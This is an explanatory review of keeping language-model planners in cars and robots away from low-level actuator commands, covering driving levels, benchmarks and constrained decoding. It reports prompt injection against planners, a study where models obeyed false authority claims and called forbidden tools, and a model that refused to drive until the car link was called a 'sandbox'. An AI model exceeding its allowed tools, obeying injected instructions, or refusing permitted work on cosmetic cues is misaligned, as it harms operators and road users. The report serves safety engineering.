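# Keeping Language-Model Planners to High-Level Decisions: Restricting, Detecting and Reducing Low-Level Control Commands

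## What is a high-level planner, and what counts as a low-level command?

A language-model planner is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that decides what a car or robot should do and leaves the execution to something else. It might choose a goal, a manoeuvre or a piece of advice. A lower-level controller, which is fast conventional software, turns the decision into settings for the actuators. These are the devices that act physically, such as a throttle, a brake, a steering motor or the joints of a robot arm. In some cars, a human driver does the controller's work.

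Engineers restrict the planner in this way mainly because language models are slow and make mistakes. The restriction is easier to state than to enforce, because a language model outputs text, which can include "brake 0.4" as well as "keep a larger gap". *MILD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a driver-assistance system whose planner may advise the driver and suggest settings but may not work the pedals or the wheel. Any explicit throttle, brake or steering command in the planner's text invalidates the output. A role violation is a planner output that contains a low-level command the planner's role forbids. To count or prevent role violations, engineers first have to define a low-level command.

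### One decision on a wet road

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h on a two-lane expressway, in heavy rain and dense traffic. The car 60 m ahead has slowed to 80 km/h, so the gap shrinks by about 2.8 m every second and will reach 40 m in roughly seven seconds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving*, calculated a minimum gap of 40 m for a speed of 80 km/h, and rain is a reason to keep a larger one.

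The planner has a few seconds to choose between changing lane and staying put. The next lane is full, so it stays, and its output amounts to "keep this lane, follow at 50 m or more". A second program, the trajectory planner, computes the car's target position and speed for each moment of the next several seconds. It might reduce the speed evenly from 25 to about 22 metres per second over six seconds, which leaves a gap of about 52 m. Many times a second, the controller compares the planned speed and position with the measured ones and outputs numerical commands for slightly less throttle, light braking if that is not enough, and half a degree of steering to stay centred in the lane.

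The planner in Wang and colleagues' system stops earlier, and the driver keeps authority over the vehicle. Their sample output for rain and dense traffic starts with an objective about poor visibility and safe headway. Next comes a message to the driver to "maintain a larger distance", with a rationale and supporting evidence such as the heavy rain and the driver's anxious expression. If the car has assistance functions, the planner can also suggest a following gap for them.

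Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, present a general model of this difference in pace. The language model acts as a slow supervisor that updates the controller's parameters every few seconds or minutes, while the controller runs at millisecond rates. The controller keeps the last parameters it received between calls and when a call fails. Even in the mild scene above, if a planner takes three seconds to answer, the gap will have shrunk by 8 m and the answer will be out of date.

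### Strategic, tactical and operational

The usual way to sort these decisions comes from the Dutch psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels in a 1985 chapter on models of driver behaviour. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces the division back to his inaugural lecture of 1971. The engineering body SAE International adopted the division in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The time scales below come from Liu and colleagues, except the controller's, which comes from Du and Chan. The chain of components follows *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020).

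| Level | Time scale | In the rain scene | Component in an automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Minutes to hours | Take the expressway; accept a later arrival | Route planner |
| Tactical | Seconds | Stay behind the slowing car; widen the gap | Behaviour planner, then trajectory planner |
| Operational | Hundreds of milliseconds for a human, milliseconds for software | Ease the throttle; correct the steering | Controller |

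In this scheme a lane change is tactical. SAE International places deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes at that level, along with choosing an appropriate speed. Tactical choices can also depend on personal preference. Liu and colleagues had four people judge lane changes in a driving simulator, and models fitted to each person matched that person's choices 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 75.7% for models without the fitting. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with giving such choices to a planner that has access to the driver's preferences.

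Papers on language models use these words more loosely, and a lane change they call "strategic" is usually tactical in Michon's scheme. Wang and colleagues call their planner a "strategy agent", but the following gap it recommends is a tactical matter. It also recommends a driving mode, which is closer to strategic, at least as Liu and colleagues use the term, and a cabin temperature, which is outside Michon's scheme.

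The meaning of "low-level" also varies, so the same list of positions and speeds can be "high-level" in one paper and "low-level" in another. In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the low-level actions are the operational ones, such as keeping the car on its path. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) uses the word for the motion planner that computes the trajectory, one step above the actuators. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) replaces Michon's levels with three of its own (sensorimotor, egocentric reasoning and social-cognitive) and puts direct physical commands in the sensorimotor level.

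### What the SAE automation levels settle

J3016 is better known for a different set of levels, numbered 0 to 5, which describe how a person and a car share the driving. At Level 0 the person does all of it. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both; the driver supervises at both levels. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the real-time driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, within the conditions it was designed for, and Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. The newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the numbers but replaces the short names with plainer descriptions. For example, Level 2, formerly "partial driving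 automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed with continual supervision.

Wang and colleagues designed their system for Level 2 cars. Their planner would not by itself raise a car's level, because SAE International's taxonomy excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver.

These levels do not define where a planner's role should end. They treat the whole driving automation system as a single actor, alongside the human user and the rest of the vehicle, and do not divide the work inside it. A car could be Level 4 whether its language model only picks lanes or sets the steering angle.

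### How text becomes motion

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "to keep a safe distance", the continuations "increase the gap" and "apply brake 0.3" both have some probability. The basic procedure doesn't forbid the second, though designers can add such a limit, for instance by fixing the fields and values an output may contain. The choice of token usually involves chance, and as Du and Chan point out, identical prompts can yield different outputs. One answer without low-level commands is therefore weak evidence that the next will also have none.

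At the other end of the chain, a common method for the controller is model predictive control. The controller holds a simple mathematical model of the car. At each step it uses the model to predict the next few seconds under different sequences of inputs, finds the sequence with the lowest cost, applies only the first input, and starts again with fresh measurements. For speed alone, the problem can look like this:

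$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[q\,(v_{k+1}-v^{\mathrm{ref}}_{k+1})^2 + r\,u_k^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{k+1}=v_k+u_k\,\Delta t,\quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *v*^ref the target speed, *u* the acceleration (negative when braking), Δ*t* the length of a step and *N* the number of steps ahead. The weight *q* penalises deviation from the target speed, and *r* penalises harsh acceleration or braking. Another program converts the chosen acceleration into throttle or brake.

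A planner can shape this problem without issuing pedal commands by setting the desired speed, tightening the limits on acceleration, or changing the weights. Wang and colleagues cite LanguageMPC, which takes the last approach by having the language model adapt the controller's parameter matrices.

### Where the border lies

A low-level command is an instruction that sets an actuator or its immediate target. "Throttle 0.3" and "steer 5 degrees left" are low-level commands because the only work left is to make the device reach the value. "Follow at 50 m" is not a low-level command, because the controller still has to calculate when to reduce the throttle, whether to brake and how hard.

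Many outputs a planner might plausibly write fall between these examples. A target speed, for instance, can be high-level or low-level depending on how often it may change and by how much, which can't be told from the wording of the command. SAE International counts the choice of speed as tactical, and a driver who sets the cruise control to 80 km/h is not working the throttle. But a planner that issued a new target ten times a second would in effect be working the throttle, as would one that dropped the target from 90 km/h to zero in a single step.

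Waypoints, the points a car should pass through, raise a similar problem. A few points along the middle of a lane leave the speed open, but attaching times to them fixes it. If a planner places points half a second apart, at successive spacings of 12.5, 12 and 11.5 m, it has ordered a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the controller can only brake at that rate or miss the points. Michon's scheme does not settle whether such planning is high-level, because *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* classes motion planning as tactical, while Liu and colleagues class generating a lane-change trajectory as operational. Among the earlier systems that Wang and colleagues review, GPT-Driver predicts the car's trajectory and DriveGPT4 predicts control signals directly. By the definition above, DriveGPT4 issues low-level commands, while GPT-Driver's output is just above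 that level.

"Stop now" is even harder to classify. Liu and colleagues list stops among tactical manoeuvres, but SAE International treats braking for a sudden obstacle as operational, and the phrase alone doesn't show which is meant. It is a request for a manoeuvre if it starts a routine in which the controller chooses where and how hard to brake, but a brake command if the receiving software translates it straight into full brake pressure.

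"Please brake" is hard to classify when it is said to a human driver. It names an actuator, so a literal reading of the rule against explicit brake commands would reject it. But the driver can ignore it, and the car brakes only if the driver presses the pedal. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their sample output by asking the driver to keep more distance, without mentioning the brake.

Changes to the controller itself are easy to overlook. Du and Chan include controller gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts, among the things a supervising language model may adjust. In the formula above, lowering *r* makes the car brake harder in every later situation, which is arguably a larger intervention than pressing the brake once, but a search for the word "brake" would not detect it.

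The rule in *MILD* also has an exception. The planner may not set the throttle, but it may specify a cabin temperature of 23 degrees and a low fan level, even though a fan is also an actuator. The rule protects the actuators that move the car, which seems sensible, rather than separating abstract outputs from concrete ones. "No low-level commands" is therefore shorthand for a narrower restriction.

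The answer in each of these cases depends on the system. Designers have to choose where the border lies and write down which actuators it covers, whether advice to a human counts, and how far and how often any permitted number may change. Wang and colleagues ban explicit throttle, brake and steering commands "or equivalent control token". Whoever builds the check must decide what counts as equivalent, and so must settle most of the cases above. Two teams that interpret the phrase differently could report different violation rates (the share of outputs with a violation) for the same text.

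### The same border in a robot arm

A robot arm has a similar chain. When someone asks it to clear a table, a planner may name an object and an action, such as "pick up the red cup". Other software finds a grip, plans a path for the hand and computes the joint angles along it, and motor controllers hold the joints to those angles. The command "joint 3 to 45 degrees" is the counterpart of "steer 5 degrees left", and a list of hand positions is as hard to classify as a list of waypoints.

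*Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this division of labour hierarchical and contrasts it with end-to-end systems, which don't separate planning from control. Those systems rely on vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce the motion directly. RT-2, which the paper credits with introducing the idea, divides the range of possible robot actions into discrete steps and gives each step a token, so it can generate movements the same way other models generate sentences. Motion values are therefore RT-2's intended output, but they would be a violation if they came from a planner restricted to high-level decisions.

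## Why keep a language model away from the actuators?

Engineers can train a language model to output motion directly, as they did with RT-2. The usual reasons for keeping one away from the actuators are that language models respond slowly, their numbers are imprecise, their commands may be physically impossible for the car or robot, and nobody has settled who is liable for their mistakes. Some of these reasons depend on how good current models are, and general-purpose models became much better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026.

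### Delay and collisions

*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a review of language models for driving that also reports new experiments, concludes that these models should not have direct low-level control of a vehicle's safety-critical functions. Part of the evidence comes from LaMPilot-Bench, a simulated driving test. The model receives a description of the traffic and a short instruction, such as to move to the middle lane and drive at 30 mph, and writes a small program to carry out the instruction.

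OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) completed 72.4% of the tasks without examples and collided in 4.1% of them. When people gave it feedback on its programs, it completed 92.7% and the collision rate fell to 0.9%. A human driver completed 98% and never collided. Two conventional rule-based programs never collided either, but they ignored the instructions and completed at most 20.4% of the tasks.

Cui and colleagues regard any persistent collision rate as unacceptable on a real road. That standard is reasonable, but the figures are weaker evidence for restricting the model than they appear. All the percentages for the runs with human feedback fit a sample of 110 scenes, which would make 0.9% a single collision. More importantly, GPT-4 wrote programs that called ready-made functions, such as one that proceeds at a given speed, rather than operating the pedals directly. Most of its output was therefore already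 high-level by the definition above. Taking away low-level control would not have prevented one failure that the review prints, in which the program stops only for a car closer than 5 m and so sets off at the speed limit when a stationary car is 6.8 m ahead.

The review attributes most of the failures to delay. The model cannot reconsider at every moment, so its program has to anticipate what the surrounding traffic will do. The delay supports restriction more directly, and the researchers also measured it on a real Lexus. GPT-4, running in the cloud, took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to answer, during which a car at 90 km/h covers 30 to 45 m. A smaller onboard model that could read camera images took 1.6 to 2 seconds. GPT-4o, a larger model that can also read images, took about 5 seconds, during which the car would cover about 125 m.

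The delay also varies with the length of the prompt and the amount of reasoning a question needs, so engineers can't guarantee a maximum. In their real car, Cui and colleagues therefore let the model adjust settings such as the target speed and left steering and braking to conventional software.

### Numbers a car cannot follow

A language model writes a steering angle or a position the same way it writes any other text, and the result can be badly wrong. Cui and colleagues asked several small models from 2024 to predict a car's path from recorded drives, and counted a prediction as a failure if it was more than 10 m off within the first second. Before any training on driving data, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B failed in about 24% of cases and LLaVA-1.6-7B in 4%. After training, the first two models' failure rates fell below 0.1% but LLaVA's rose to 55%, so training does not reliably prevent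 gross errors.

Subtler errors are harder to catch. For example, "Steer 20 degrees left" may be reasonable at walking pace but impossible to follow safely at 90 km/h. A model predictive controller keeps its commands within set limits, but a language model has no such limits built in. Another program can clamp an excessive value to the nearest permitted one, but the car then does something the model did not plan.

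### Liability and misuse

If a model misreads an ambiguous request and contributes to a crash, responsibility could fall on the passenger, the carmaker or the model's developer. Cui and colleagues call this problem unresolved and note that rule-based checks on the model's output don't settle it. Restricting the model to high-level decisions doesn't settle it either, but it does make the record clearer, because the planner's requests and the controller's actions can be logged separately.

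They also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A harmless-looking conversation about routes could contain a command that changes how the car drives. The attack can still work on a planner without access to the brakes, but the attacker gains only the planner's powers.

### The case for direct control

The main argument against keeping a language model away from the actuators is that a sentence carries too little information. A planner that detects a cyclist wobbling ahead might send the controller the instruction "pass with more room", but this leaves out the cyclist's exact position, the rhythm of the wobble and the planner's uncertainty about both. Shentu, Wu and colleagues made a version of this argument in their 2024 paper *From LLMs to Actions*, which introduced a method called Latent Codes as Bridges. Some tasks, such as a dance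 routine, also don't break down into steps that are easy to put into words.

In this design, the language model produces a special token, and the controller receives the list of numbers that represents this token inside the model. Training adjusts those numbers to carry the information the controller needs. On two simulated robot benchmarks, this worked better than passing plain language from planner to controller. However, it makes a planner's role harder to enforce, because people can't read the numbers and a program can't search them for a brake command.

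Vision-language-action models remove the division between planning and control altogether. One example is Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model for self-driving cars. The newsletter *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reported that a joint project with Mercedes-Benz was due on the road in early 2026. Developers train such models on driving or robot data, so GPT-4's collisions are weak evidence against them.

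Dividing the work also has drawbacks. An instruction can be vague, or out of date by the time the controller acts on it, and someone has to design an interface that suits both the planner and the controller. In principle, a single model that perceives the road and controls the car avoids these problems.

### Four general models drive a Corolla

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested direct control of a car by general-purpose models that probably had no training for driving. Earlier language models in real cars either had such training, like Wayve's LINGO-2, or ran on top of a conventional driving system. The researchers fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a comma four, a small computer that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot, and connected it to a laptop running the model. The model had three tools, which let it look through the cameras, stop the car, or set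 it in motion by choosing a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration.

openpilot still converted these choices into limited steering torque and tracked the requested speed, so the model did not command the motors themselves. But a steering percentage is the immediate target of an actuator, so it counts as a low-level command.

The course, marked with cones in an empty car park, was 127 metres long and had a speed limit of 3.5 metres per second (about 13 km/h). A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation and reviewed its mistakes between attempts. The table shows the share of the course each attempt covered and the median time between a model's last tool use and its next motion command.

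| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, whereas a person would need well under a minute. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking because the car had left the course or was about to hit something. There were no collisions. The ranking is tentative because each model had only one conversation. Still, a general-purpose model drove a real car around a course, which the older results gave little reason to expect.

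Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. A restricted planner could make the same mistake, and an instruction to "keep right of the cones" would also have sent the car the wrong way. The two best failed attempts got further. Astra sped up too early and began a right turn too late. Fable requested 30% steering for the same turn, which was far too gentle for a car with a turning radius of about 16 m.

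Delay made these errors worse, because the car kept moving while the model was thinking. The car typically drove 4 m after the camera took the last picture Astra had seen and before Astra's command took effect. At 90 km/h, it would travel more than 120 m during a delay of 4.9 seconds, almost the length of the whole course. Fable usually let its commands expire and thought while the car stood still, so in its second attempt the car was moving only 15% of the time. After its second attempt, Grok correctly concluded that it should replace each command before the old one ran out. It still let every command expire in the third attempt, so models can evidently work out what good control requires without being able to do it.

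One part of the study favours direct control. Ramabadran and colleagues began with a higher-level interface, in which the model drew a path and other software followed it. The models judged distances in metres poorly, and the software repeatedly rejected paths the car couldn't follow. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model planned, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer lined up with it. Having the model set the steering directly as a percentage worked better, partly because it could compare the percentage it had requested with the one the wheel had reached. The researchers did not run a controlled comparison, but their experience suggests that a higher-level command isn't always easier for a model to get right.

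In the same study, Astra often refused to drive a real car during development, while Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Assurances about safety only made Astra refuse sooner. The refusals stopped after the researchers removed most reminders of the physical stakes and gave the connection to the car a name containing the word "sandbox". It would be hard to rely on a model to brake or steer if such details determine whether it refuses.

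### Humanoids and robot arms

Evaluators have also begun to give general-purpose models control of robots. In the research preview *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how well language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, so it can't succeed just by repeating the movements it practised.

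Newer models have clearly improved at controlling physical robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Models from more than one developer have this ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test with physical robot arms.

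*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks general language models first and second in an index of robot ability, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. Playground sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

These scores depend heavily on what is between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Anthropic may have tested older models than GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, a high score for a language model "controlling a robot" may partly reflect the quality of the controller beneath it.

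Success with a robot arm also does not carry over easily to a car. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm and got an impressive picture after five iterations. A painting robot can pause between brushstrokes or start again on a fresh sheet, but a car in traffic cannot stop whenever the planner needs time or undo a mistake.

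### A test of the split

These results don't show whether a given model does better as a planner or in direct control. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in seven video-game environments. In its system, a vision-language model watches the game and writes short instructions such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe", and a smaller network, the controller, chooses an action at every step.

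To train the controller, the researchers first let it play without instructions. GPT-4o then looked at stretches of that play and wrote a fitting instruction for each one. The controller learned to reproduce the recorded actions when given the matching instruction, while also learning to score points in the game. The planner needed no extra training.

The table compares three arrangements. Each game has its own scale, and higher is better.

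| Game | GPT-4o plans, controller acts | GPT-4o acts directly | Controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 891 | 670 | 809 |
| Minecraft (find a diamond) | 11.7 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Crafter | 14.1 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepMind Lab | 76 | 56 | 67 |
| Overcooked | 193.2 | 180.4 | 170.2 |
| Pico Park | 70.1 | 50.3 | 30.7 |
| MindCraft | 70.2 | 50.2 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o and the controller together did best in every game. When each was used alone, the controller did better in Atari, Crafter and DeepMind Lab, and GPT-4o did better in Minecraft and in the three cooperative games at the bottom of the table, where players have to divide up the work.

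This comparison is not entirely fair to direct control, because the controller had trained on each game for millions of steps and GPT-4o had not. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by training another model, Qwen-VL-2.5-72B, to output game actions itself. It scored lower in all seven games than it did as a planner, for example 45 against 77 in DeepMind Lab. This is fairly good evidence that separating planning from control helps, at least with models of that generation.

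The split also dealt with delay. In Minecraft the planner took about a second per answer on average, and 5% of answers took longer than 1.7 seconds. The game ran at 37.5 steps per second when the controller kept acting while the planner worked, but at only 13.4 when it had to wait. The drawback of not waiting was that a new instruction arrived about 51 steps, or roughly 1.4 seconds, after the controller had finished the old one. The controller followed between 86% and 97% of instructions, depending on the game and the planner, and most often failed on vague ones such as "explore a bit more". These failures show the loss of information that critics of language interfaces describe, though the loss here was small compared with the benefit.

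All the planners were older than the models that drove the Corolla, and the scores measure success in games, not safety. A newer model acting directly might well narrow the gap.

### What better models change

Language models' imprecision with numbers is the reason for restricting them that is most likely to weaken. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but in the following three months the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold. If models keep improving at anything like this rate, their poor sense of distance will soon stop being a good reason to restrict them.

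Delay depends on the model and where it runs. Cui and colleagues also built ViLaD, a driving model that fills in many tokens of its answer at once instead of writing them one by one. Small versions on board a car took 0.18 seconds to choose a parking space and 0.32 seconds to follow a driving instruction, with success rates of 95% and 86%. That is fast enough for many tactical decisions but still slow for a controller. These models were specialised, and the general ones in *DrivingBench* took between 5 and 22 seconds. Models often perform better when they reason for longer, so a more capable model isn't necessarily faster. Running the model in the cloud adds about 0.3 seconds of delay from the mobile network, and a better model won't help when the connection drops.

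More capable models also produce more physically feasible commands, but guaranteeing feasibility takes something outside the model that limits what reaches the actuators. Testing alone is a poor substitute. A model that drives through 110 test scenes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million scenes without a collision, and a new version of the model would need new tests. This may not matter much for a slow robot arm behind a fence, but it is probably the best technical reason to keep a separate controller in a car, however well the model drives.

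Better driving would not resolve concerns about prompt injection, liability or authority. A more skilful model can still receive a malicious instruction, and a court will still want to know who was responsible. In Wang and colleagues' system, the driver keeps authority over the vehicle, so even a planner that braked at exactly the right moment would have taken a decision that belonged to the driver.

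## How can the planner's output be restricted by design?

Designers can restrict a planner's output when the model writes it or when other software acts on it. An instruction in the prompt only influences what the model writes. A menu of manoeuvres limits one choice in the output, while a schema (a fixed list of fields and permitted values) covers the whole output. The tightest schemas accept only symbols, such as the name of an object or a manoeuvre, and leave almost no room for sentences or measurements. Menus and schemas are stronger when software enforces them, but several of the systems below only ask the model to comply.

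### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest restriction is a sentence in the prompt such as "Do not give throttle, brake or steering commands". It needs no extra software and works with any model, but it only makes a forbidden command less likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that a model can still produce unwanted text after prompting or fine-tuning.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) directly compared prompts and structural limits, using software tools rather than vehicles. Uppala gave three language models 200 tasks designed to elicit calls to tools outside their role. A tool here is a function of an online service, such as issuing refunds. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told a model with an analytics role to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

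Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the models got no guidance about which tools they could use. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a program between the model and the tools removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model called a forbidden tool.

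| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In Uppala's study, the range was 48.5% to 68.5% with no instruction and 4.0% to 37.0% when the models were explicitly told not to use the tools. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, mistakenly cite the first range as the result of prompt-only control. Uppala's abstract makes this mistake easy because it gives the higher rates and adds that the models had explicit instructions not to use the tools.

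The instruction therefore helped two models a lot and the third only a little. False claims of authority, like the one about the refund, worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 96% of cases without the list and 22% with it. When a request only implied the forbidden action, Qwen did no better with the list (58%) than without it (52%).

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Uppala designed the tasks so that a forbidden tool was the best fit, required the models to call some tool, and tried only one wording of the prompt. None of the three models is close to the current frontier. We can't infer from these rates how often a driving planner would ignore its instructions.

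The zeros are more a consequence of the design than an experimental finding. The program checks every call a second time, in case a model names a tool that was not on its list, so a forbidden call fails whatever the model writes, provided the tools are labeled correctly. Similarly, a planner can't work a car's brake if no software connects its output to the brake.

Removing tools had mixed effects on legitimate work. In a separate test of 140 permitted requests, where the models could choose not to call a tool, Llama succeeded 82.1% of the time with the forbidden tools removed and 77.9% with the list in the prompt. Qwen's success rate was lower with the tools removed (48.6% versus 60.7%), and Haiku's hardly differed.

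### A menu of manoeuvres

A menu gives the planner a few named options. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a menu to guide a car's path. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a passenger's request into a script of manoeuvres. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) simulates a coach that advises a human driver and can intervene.

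| System | Menu | What else the model writes | What acts on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LEFT, RIGHT or KEEP, plus a driving style | Its reasoning | A path search, then a model predictive controller |
| Liu, Gong and colleagues | Keep lane, change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, brake | Conditions for switching between manoeuvres | A motion planner for each manoeuvre, then a controller |
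| Prahlad and colleagues | NONE, WARNING or ACTUATE | One sentence for the driver | The driver, or the car directly |

In Agentic Fast-Slow Planning, the model writes a short sequence of directives, and the driving style sets a reference speed. A*, a standard path-finding method, then searches for the lowest-cost route. Steps that carry out the current directive lower the cost of a route, steps that postpone or repeat it raise the cost slightly, and steps that contradict it raise the cost a lot. Because these are costs and not hard rules, the search can delay a LEFT that would run into an obstacle. But it can't skip a directive, since a route counts as complete only when it has carried out the whole sequence.

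The menu doesn't cover another module in this system, in which a language model adjusts the cost weights of the search based on measurements of the resulting path. This resembles changing a controller's gains, and a check on the directives alone would not detect it.

Liu, Gong and colleagues call the model only once per request, to write a script. The script can only switch between ready-made motion planners, which compute the trajectories. For "I feel unsafe", it might move the car to the left lane, accelerate and then keep the lane. Each switch has a trigger, such as a gap of more than 20 m, which ordinary software checks against the live traffic. "Brake" in such a script is a manoeuvre rather than a low-level command, because a motion planner still works out how the car should slow down.

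The researchers tested the system in simulated traffic on a benchmark of 1,050 passenger requests. It completed 84% of the requests and avoided a collision in 99% of scenarios. A baseline that kept consulting the model during the drive completed 51% and avoided a collision in 92%. Delaying the model's answers reduced the number of requests completed, but safety scores stayed stable. A permitted manoeuvre can still be a bad choice. With only the acceleration planner running, the car avoided a collision in 57% of scenarios.

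The driving coach has the smallest menu, but its model has the most direct access to the car. The model writes one line, made up of one of the three words followed by a message. If the word is WARNING, the software passes advice to the driver. If it is ACTUATE, the software sends an actuation command to the car, much as a driving instructor might use a second brake pedal. ACTUATE is a low-level command by the test applied to "stop now" above, because the software translates it straight into action. It contains no number or pedal name, so a search for the word "brake" would miss it.

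The prompt gives the model numerical rules for choosing a word. For a stop sign, it must write ACTUATE if the distance is 25 metres or less and the speed is above 2.5 metres per second. Ordinary software could apply this rule exactly in one line of code, but language models are less dependable. With the smallest of the three Llama 3 models that Prahlad and colleagues tried, the simulated car failed to stop at the sign because the model did not produce the right instructions or commands. The system falls back on an action such as emergency braking when an answer arrives too late, but this does not catch a wrong answer that arrives on time.

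Both the coach and Agentic Fast-Slow Planning rely on the prompt to set the format, so nothing stops the model from writing a word outside the allowed list. The receiving software can reject such a word, or designers can prevent the model from writing it.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes a menu or schema binding while the model is writing. Designers first write a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines which texts are permitted. *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark for such methods, gives the procedure as a loop (*JSONSchemaBench* (2025)):

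1. A checker reads the text so far and works out its position in the grammar.
2. The checker produces a mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden at this point.
3. The language model computes a score for every token, as usual.
4. The software applies the mask, which gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero.
5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that ends the output.

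*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the resulting probability of a token *v* as

$$q(v)=\frac{e^{\ell(v)}\,\mathbf{1}[v\in A]}{\sum_{w\in A}e^{\ell(w)}}$$

Here ℓ(*v*) is the model's score for the token and *A* is the set of allowed tokens. The term **1**[*v* ∈ *A*] equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other.

Suppose a field accepts only KEEP, LEFT and RIGHT, and each is a single token. The model gives BRAKE a probability of 40%, KEEP 30%, LEFT 20% and RIGHT 10%. The mask removes BRAKE, and dividing the other probabilities by their total, 60%, gives KEEP 50%, LEFT 33% and RIGHT 17%. The model cannot output BRAKE in this field, regardless of the prompt or what a passenger says.

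The same method works for a whole schema. Many schemas use JSON, a text format that puts named fields between braces. In a simple grammar from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow the opening brace, so the mask blocks everything else. The checker must also look ahead and block any token that no continuation could turn into a valid output, according to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025). This is complicated because the model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. A single token may contain the end of a word, a quotation mark and a comma.

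Constrained decoding used to be slow, since the checker may have to test a very large vocabulary at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does most of this checking in advance. It computes masks for JSON schemas up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and the model then generates text almost as fast as without a grammar. Delay is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave out constrained decoding, even in a car.

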